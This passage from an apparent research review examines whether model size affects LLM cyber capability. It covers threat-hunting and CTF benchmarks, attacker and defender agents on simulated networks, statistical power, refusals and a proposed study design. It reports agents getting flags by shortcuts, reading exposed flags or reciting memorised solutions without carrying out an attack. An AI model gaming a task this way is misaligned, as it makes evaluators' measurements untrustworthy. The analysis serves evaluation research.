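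Log analysis is easier for models when they are given a question to answer. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) contains 7,542 questions about security logs in 57 database tables. Each question gives the model some context and asks for a connected piece of evidence. The best model earned an average reward of 0.606. This score and the open-ended hunting score measure different things, so the gap between them can't show how much the question helped, but open-ended hunting also requires the model to decide what to ask.

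These results don't show whether a larger open-weight model would be better at threat hunting. A test of that would have to compare models of different sizes from the same series and, with scores this close to zero, give credit for partial progress, such as finding the first compromised machine.

### Containing an attacker on a live network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added defending agents to simulated networks under attack by another agent. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller, specialised model that companies can run on their own machines. Each defender could change passwords, add firewall rules and cut off compromised machines.

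The first tests lasted an hour each and used two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Each machine held a flag for the attacker to capture. The tests used three arrangements: one defender on a single important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with administrative control of the whole network.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | Defender controlling the network |
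|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 flags | 4 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 flags | 18–21 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |

The two defending models' results differed in only one arrangement, by a single flag. As the attacker on eight networks, however, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. A model can therefore fail to capture any flags as an attacker in this test and still stop a much better attacker.

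The tie arose because the winning defenders blocked nearly all network traffic before the attacker could get established. This required little judgement, and no defender could do better than zero captured flags. On the larger network, the blocking made every server unreachable. Defenders were scored only on captured flags, so they weren't penalised for cutting off legitimate users too.

Two longer exercises used networks from a commercial training provider and were harder. The defender started 30 minutes early, with administrator passwords and a map of the network. The table gives the number of machines the attacker took over.

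| Defender | Corporate network | Two linked organisations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13, in 4 h 11 min | 16, in about 48 h over five sessions |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13, in 12 h 9 min | 0 of 15, in 6 h 53 min |
| alias2-mini | 11 of 13, in 4 h 45 min | 0 of 15, in 4 h 39 min |

On the corporate network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for Opus 4.6. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this ten times faster, but those times give a factor of six.) However, alias2-mini changed no passwords and eventually locked itself out. The lockout didn't cause the loss, because the attacker had gained control of all user accounts in the second hour and the lockout came in the fourth.

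Opus 4.6 did change the passwords, which slowed the attacker. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new passwords.

The tie on the second network is weaker evidence than it appears. The defender using alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. The comparison with 16 machines also overstates the effect of either defender, because the attacker needed many hours to take that many and took three in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours.

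Chance may explain part of the difference on the corporate network as well. In another undefended session there, the attacker took only 6 machines, the same number as when Opus 4.6 was defending, although workstation crashes had hindered it.

In the paper's headline result, defenders cut attacker success from 41–100% to 0–55%. The 55% is a ratio: 6 machines were lost with Opus 4.6 defending, versus 11 with no defender. The 0–55% range excludes alias2-mini's failure on the corporate network and the defenders placed on one machine, against which the attacker captured 60–70% of the flags. How much a defender helped therefore depended heavily on where it was and what it did.

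The paper gives no parameter count for either model, which is the main problem with using it to judge the effect of size. The smaller model, alias2-mini, is also specialised, and the researchers wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 without adapting them for alias2-mini. The lead researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, so they have an interest in showing that it is a capable defender. At most, the results suggest that a smaller model can manage routine hardening of a known network but struggles to decide which weaknesses matter.

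### The claim of an intermediate best size

Tan and colleagues base their condensing law on how a model's early layers affect its later ones. If the early layers replace an irregularity with what normal input would contain, the evidence of an attack never reaches the later layers.

The argument uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Let *A* be the input, *S* the correct label (for example, "attack") and *Z* the model's internal representation of the input. The share of the security information that survives is

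retention = *I*(*Z*;*S*) / *I*(*A*;*S*).

Tan and colleagues then multiply retention by the model's knowledge of the normal world to get its "usable security information". Knowledge rises with model size and retention falls, so they expect the product to peak at an intermediate size.

The derivation assumes that the test input was not in the training data and that the normal part of an input says nothing about whether it is an attack. It also assumes that the representation depends on the input only through the repaired version. The result depends mostly on this last assumption, because it means that anything the model repairs is lost. In the usual language model design, each layer adds to the output of the previous one and can draw on representations of earlier text, so a model can guess the normal version while keeping the original.

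Even with these assumptions, the mathematics doesn't establish a peak. If ε is the chance that the model fails to recover the normal content, and that content has |Λ| possible values, the paper's limit on retention is

retention ≤ (ε · log₂|Λ| + 1) / *I*(*A*;*S*).

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the right-hand side is always at least 1. Retention can't exceed 1 anyway, so the limit adds no constraint when the task is deciding whether an input is an attack. A tighter inequality would fix this, but the paper still wouldn't show that a model with a lot of knowledge must repair inputs, only that a model needs a lot of knowledge to repair them well.

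Tan and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying knowledge by retention is also an assumption. If a larger model doubles its knowledge from 1 to 2 while its retention falls from 0.9 to 0.8, its usable information still rises from 0.9 to 1.6. Usable information would peak only if retention eventually fell proportionally faster than knowledge grew, and the derivation does not show at what size that would happen.

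Tan and colleagues tested part of the mechanism on Pythia, a series of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. They fed the models values from web requests, using a dataset of 19,304 normal items and 11,763 attacks, of which 10,852 were attempts to manipulate a database. They measured the distance between the average representations of normal and attacked inputs at the 8th and 12th layers. This distance fell as model size increased in all eight attack conditions. The paper plots the distances but doesn't report their numerical values.

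The distance between group averages can shrink without any loss of information. If the distance falls from 10 to 6 while the spread within each group falls from 5 to 2, the groups go from 2 spreads apart to 3 and become easier to separate. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each model's representations and see whether it performs worse for larger models.

Comparing the same layer across sizes is also a problem because larger models have more layers. Layer 12 is the last in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but only a third of the way through the 12-billion-parameter one. The distance may also partly reflect a difference in source, because the normal items came from a simulated Spanish-language shop and the attacks came from automated testing tools.

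The second experiment compared twelve models on 1,000 records. StarCore, which was specially trained on security data, beat the others despite being smaller, so the experiment also supports the view that training affects defensive ability.

*DefenderBench* gives little support to the theory that defensive ability peaks at a certain model size, at least up to 70 billion parameters. Scores for detecting malicious messages and websites rose at every step in size from 1 to 70 billion. A peak could exist at a larger size, but most models that people run on their own hardware are smaller than that.

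The argument is even harder to extend to agents that use tools. In the test by Chona and colleagues, the model queried a database, which matches the exact characters in a record regardless of what the model predicts. A scanner or a debugger also works on the original data. These tools can therefore return an anomaly that the model would have missed when reading the raw log.

Tools don't remove the problem completely, because the model must still choose what to search for and read the results. A very large model might dismiss a strange result as a harmless mistake. But in the documented failures, defending agents stopped searching too early, left factory passwords in place or protected the wrong machine. Better planning could prevent these mistakes, and the condensing argument doesn't imply that planning gets worse with size.

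## Whether existing comparisons can isolate size

Existing comparisons rarely isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways. Most comparisons also use too few runs and targets to measure a moderate effect. Counting or excluding refusals can also change whether a result looks like chance.

### What changes along with size

*CyberCertBench* (2026), a test of the knowledge needed for security certifications, found a strong positive correlation between parameter count and score among open-weight models. But Llama 2 70B scored well below Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are newer models of about the same size, and Qwen3 14B scored close to Llama 3.1 405B. The correlation therefore mixes the effects of size and release date.

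Statisticians call this confounding: a second factor varies with the one under study and also affects the result. Suppose that scores follow

score = *a* + *b* · log₂(*N*) + *c* · *T*,

where *N* is the parameter count, *T* the release date in years, *b* the gain per doubling of size and *c* the gain per year. An analyst who leaves out the release date will measure a gain per doubling of *b* + *c* · *d*, where *d* is how many years newer the models are, on average, for each doubling in size. If *b* is 2 points, *c* is 10 points and *d* is 0.3 years, the apparent gain is 5 points per doubling, more than twice the true one. If the larger models in the sample are older, *d* is negative and the analyst may miss a real effect.

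A regression can adjust for such factors if someone has recorded them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this for 41 open-weight models on a test of reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs. Its regression included parameter count, the amount of training text and whether the model had instruction tuning, a kind of post-training. Only parameter count had a clear effect, about 8 points for every tenfold increase, and the three factors together explained 44% of the variation. Cyber researchers have tested far fewer models under the same conditions, and developers rarely describe their post-training in enough detail for a regression to include it.

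Harness and token budget often change as well. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the PentestGPT harness on three practice machines. The older version ran the open-weight Kimi K2.5, with a person typing the commands it proposed. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 without human help. The older system solved the easiest machine in all five trials but stalled on the other two after completing 7 to 9 of 14 subtasks. The newer system solved every machine in all three trials.

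Lovelace and colleagues write that they "can describe the trend but not explain it" because the model, harness, autonomy and memory design all changed together. The open-weight model ran only in the weaker harness, and the closed model, whose size is unpublished, ran only in the stronger one.

The same study also includes a more controlled comparison, in which the researchers gave the newer system an extra memory of earlier findings and changed nothing else. On one machine, the average number of planning decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3. The researchers did not attribute the drop to the memory, partly because three trials per condition were too few. The agent also hadn't repeated any earlier work without the extra memory, so the memory had no repetition to prevent.

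### Testing the gap between 19% and 33%

In the Palisade study, Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed the task in 9 of 47 runs (19%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%), excluding refusals. A simple two-proportion test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. If both models had the same true completion rate, the best estimate of it would be 25 of 95, or 26.3%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores, would be

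√[0.263 × 0.737 × (1/47 + 1/48)] = 0.090, or 9.0 percentage points.

The 27-billion-parameter model's 14.2-point lead over the 122-billion-parameter model is 1.57 times its standard error. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.12), and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result doesn't show that the models are equally good either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for the larger model to a 32-point lead for the smaller one.

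The next calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a true gap between 19% and 33%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, each model needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.19 × 0.81 + 0.33 × 0.67] / 0.142² ≈ 150 runs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection (power). *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, uses the same kind of approximation. With 47 and 48 runs, the power was about 35%, so the study would probably have missed a real gap of this size.

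Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Claims that size doesn't help have the same problem. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar reports that the smaller of two models from one family solved 32 of 54 web targets and the larger solved 26, and takes this as a sign that bigger models aren't reliably better at this work. A two-proportion test gives a *p*-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A test that matched the results target by target might be more sensitive but would need the individual results.

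### Many runs on one target

More runs against the same server give a more precise comparison of models on that server, but they can't show how the models would compare on a different one. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one server with three weak services, whereas most earlier studies had only 1 to 10 runs per model. The models broke into all three services in 25, 56, 61 and 85 runs. The margin of error is about 10 points per model, so the largest gaps are far beyond chance.

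Suppose that the true gap between two models varies from target to target with a standard deviation of σ. With *k* targets and *r* runs per model on each target, the standard error of the average gap is

√[σ²/*k* + *v*/(*k* · *r*)],

where *v* is the run-to-run variance, about 0.377 for the Palisade pair. If σ is 10 percentage points, 150 runs per model give these results:

| How the 150 runs are divided | Standard error |
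|---|---|
| 150 runs on 1 target | 11.2 points |
| 10 runs on each of 15 targets | 5.6 points |
| 1 run on each of 150 targets | 5.1 points |

With one target, the standard error can't fall below 10 points, however many runs there are. The value of σ is assumed, but completion rates in the Palisade study did differ between servers.

Treating repeated runs on the same task as independent evidence overstates precision, as *evalci* warns. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends separating variation due to task difficulty from variation between runs, and notes that many benchmarks report a single run per agent with no margin of error.

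### Floors and ceilings

Tests that are too hard or too easy can hide an effect of size. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 73% multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. The same increase in odds would raise a 1% rate only to 2.7% and a 97% rate only to 98.9%. A test with a few dozen tasks would probably miss either change.

Floor and ceiling effects can also create false trends. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether the choice of harness matters more for smaller models. They ran five harnesses with four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters on 18 general computer tasks. One harness required a reply format that none of these models could handle, so its scores stayed near the bottom while other harnesses' scores improved with model size. This made the effect of the harness appear to grow with size.

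At the top of the size range, two harnesses got perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, which made the effect appear to shrink. A 3.7-billion-parameter model from a different family created an apparent peak in the middle. Wang and Huang conclude that four models are too few to settle the question. Numerical precision also varied, with 8-bit parameters in the two smallest models and 4-bit parameters in the others.

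Some tasks are impossible for any model. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and the experts rejected about a third of those tasks as broken. Including impossible tasks reduces the measured gap between any two models.

### Refusals and interrupted runs

The result of the Palisade comparison depends heavily on whether refusals count as failures. If they do, the larger model completed 9 of 124 runs (7%) and the smaller one 16 of 59 (27%), and the *p*-value falls from about 0.12 to about 0.0003.

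Including refused attempts in the calculation shows what a user would get from the unmodified model with those prompts. Excluding them is meant to measure the model's skill, but this works only if the refused attempts would have gone about as well as the others, which is doubtful when refusals depend on the prompt. The 122-billion-parameter model refused no attempts in the second stage of the study but 78% in the third.

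Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so its skill matters more for judging the danger than how often it refuses. A better test would use copies of every model with the refusals trained out, so that no runs need to be dropped because a model refused.

Refusals also affect which models researchers can test. Koyalwar left out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because they refused the work. If the missing models are among the largest, excluding them could hide an effect of size.

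Technical failures can be mistaken for refusals. In Erdem's study, Anthropic's service was overloaded during the tests, which cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs. An earlier draft counted these errors as refusals. Claude succeeded in all 61 of the other runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 85 successes, 24 more than Claude, but Claude might well have come first without the interruptions.

### Shortcuts and memorised solutions

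A correct flag doesn't prove that the model carried out the attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six leading models at 240 CTF challenges from four collections, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. All six models used the same harness, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt.

Two language models from different companies independently labeled every step of each attempt. The labels showed where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target before then. Security researchers rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated one.

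The models recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the model got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| After carrying out an attack | 72.9% |
| By working out the answer without a visible attack | 10.9% |
| Without adequate support for either | 16.2% |

The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% in the CTFTiny collection to 31.0% in Cybench. In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. In one of those cases, the model couldn't download the file it needed, but it called the challenge well known and gave the correct flag.

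Counting only flags recovered through an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 (apparently percentage points, since the overall rate falls from about 76% to 55%). It also changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean no change. Milner and colleagues found that the size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. However, all six models were strong, so the study doesn't show whether small models benefit from shortcuts as often.

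Exposed flags tend to make any effect of size look smaller. If any model can read the flag in 20% of tasks, models that solve 20% and 40% of the remaining tasks will score 36% and 52% overall. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the ratio between the scores falls from 2 to about 1.4.

Models with more total parameters store more facts, so they may appear better at hacking because they remember more published solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of challenges in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% in five live contests, where no solutions had yet been published. The live challenges may also have been harder.

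To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues told agents on the older challenges to rely on reasoning rather than prior knowledge. Successes fell from 49 of 360 to 35. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a drop that large could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.10) and the instruction may also have discouraged agents from using ordinary security knowledge. Web access had a clearer effect, raising one agent's success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution.

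### Harnesses that suit one model

Comparing models in one harness can favour whichever model suits it best. Dhakal and colleagues used only GPT models to compare general coding agents, and warn that this may have favoured OpenAI's Codex. Giving each model a different harness doesn't solve the problem. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of finding flaws in code, used one simple harness for its open-weight models and other tools for the rest, so it treats differences between models as only indicative.

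*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of rankings on nine benchmarks for general agents. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of model-harness pairs, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone.

Adding tasks can't fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

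*M* / (*M* + *X*/*k*),

where *M* is the variance between models, *X* the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better, and *k* the number of harnesses. If *M* and *X* are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, but it can reach 0.8 with four. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10.

Shi and colleagues found a much smaller role for the harness. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in a shared harness and in its own developer's harness. The range of effects was 5.2 times as large for models as for harnesses. But the models varied from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes a large model effect likely. The study also didn't test any model in another developer's harness. Both studies can be right, because a harness may have little effect on average scores and still change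 the order of closely matched models.

### A study that could isolate size

To measure the causal effect of size, a study could start with four dense models, for example at 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, with the same post-training and numerical precision. Adding the previous generation at the same sizes would let the study compare the effects of size and training. Doing this for three model families would require 24 models.

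Every model would run in three harnesses, none built for a particular model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) used a balanced design of this kind for medical tasks. This design separates the effects of the model, the harness, the fit between them and random variation between runs.

The study would also need about 40 new, unpublished tasks, checked by experts, with chains of 1 to 32 steps. Lovelace and colleagues likewise call for a target with no public solution and for testing several models in the same harness. Each combination would get five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. If the agent doesn't know its budget, researchers can also use the same attempt to see whether it would have succeeded with 1 million or 10 million tokens.

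This comes to 24 × 3 × 40 × 5 = 14,400 attempts. At $1.19 each, AISI's cost for a run of that length with V4-Pro, the total would be about $17,000. Building the tasks would be much harder than running the attempts. Auditors would check successful attempts for shortcuts.

The analysis could use a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of success:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + β*S* + *gG* + *cB* + *dL* + θ*SL* + *h* + λ*S* + *t* + *m*

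| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| *a* | Baseline for the model's family |
| β*S* | *S* is the number of doublings in size above the smallest model, and β is the effect of each doubling |
| *gG* | *G* is 0 for the older generation and 1 for the newer one, and *g* is the effect of the newer training |
| *cB* | *B* is the number of tenfold increases in token budget, and *c* is the effect of each |
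| *dL* | *L* is the number of doublings in chain length above one step, and *d* is the effect of each, probably negative |
| θ*SL* | θ is the change in the effect of size each time the chain doubles in length |
| *h* | Effect of the harness, compared with the average harness |
| λ*S* | λ is how much that harness raises or lowers the effect of size |
| *t* | Difficulty of the task beyond what its length explains |
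| *m* | The individual model's departure from the trend |

On short tasks in an average harness, a β of 0.30 would mean that each doubling of parameter count multiplies the odds of success by 1.35, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 25%. The CTF-Dojo study's results for Qwen3 models before CTF-Dojo training give roughly this value if we ignore differences between tasks.

If the size view is right, β should be large in every harness. If the training view is right, *g* should be large compared with β. For example, if *g* were 0.9 and β were 0.3, one generation of training would have the same effect as three doublings of size, or an eightfold increase. If tools and budget matter most, *c* should be large, *h* should differ greatly between harnesses, and λ should be negative for the best harnesses, which would mean that they help small models more than large ones.

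A positive θ would mean that size matters more on longer chains, as expected if gains at each step compound. If a larger model raises the success rate per step from 90% to 95%, the odds of success roughly double on a single step but rise almost sevenfold over 32 steps. Better training could have the same effect, so the analysis should also let *g* vary with chain length before attributing the result to size.

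The number of models limits the precision of β, just as the number of targets limits a comparison of two models. Individual models depart from the trend. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 4-billion one on CyberGym. If these departures have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on β would be about ±0.58 with a single series of four models, too wide to distinguish 0.30 from zero. With all 24 models, the margin would be about ±0.11. Few developers release four dense sizes in two successive generations, so a developer may have to train some of the models for the study.
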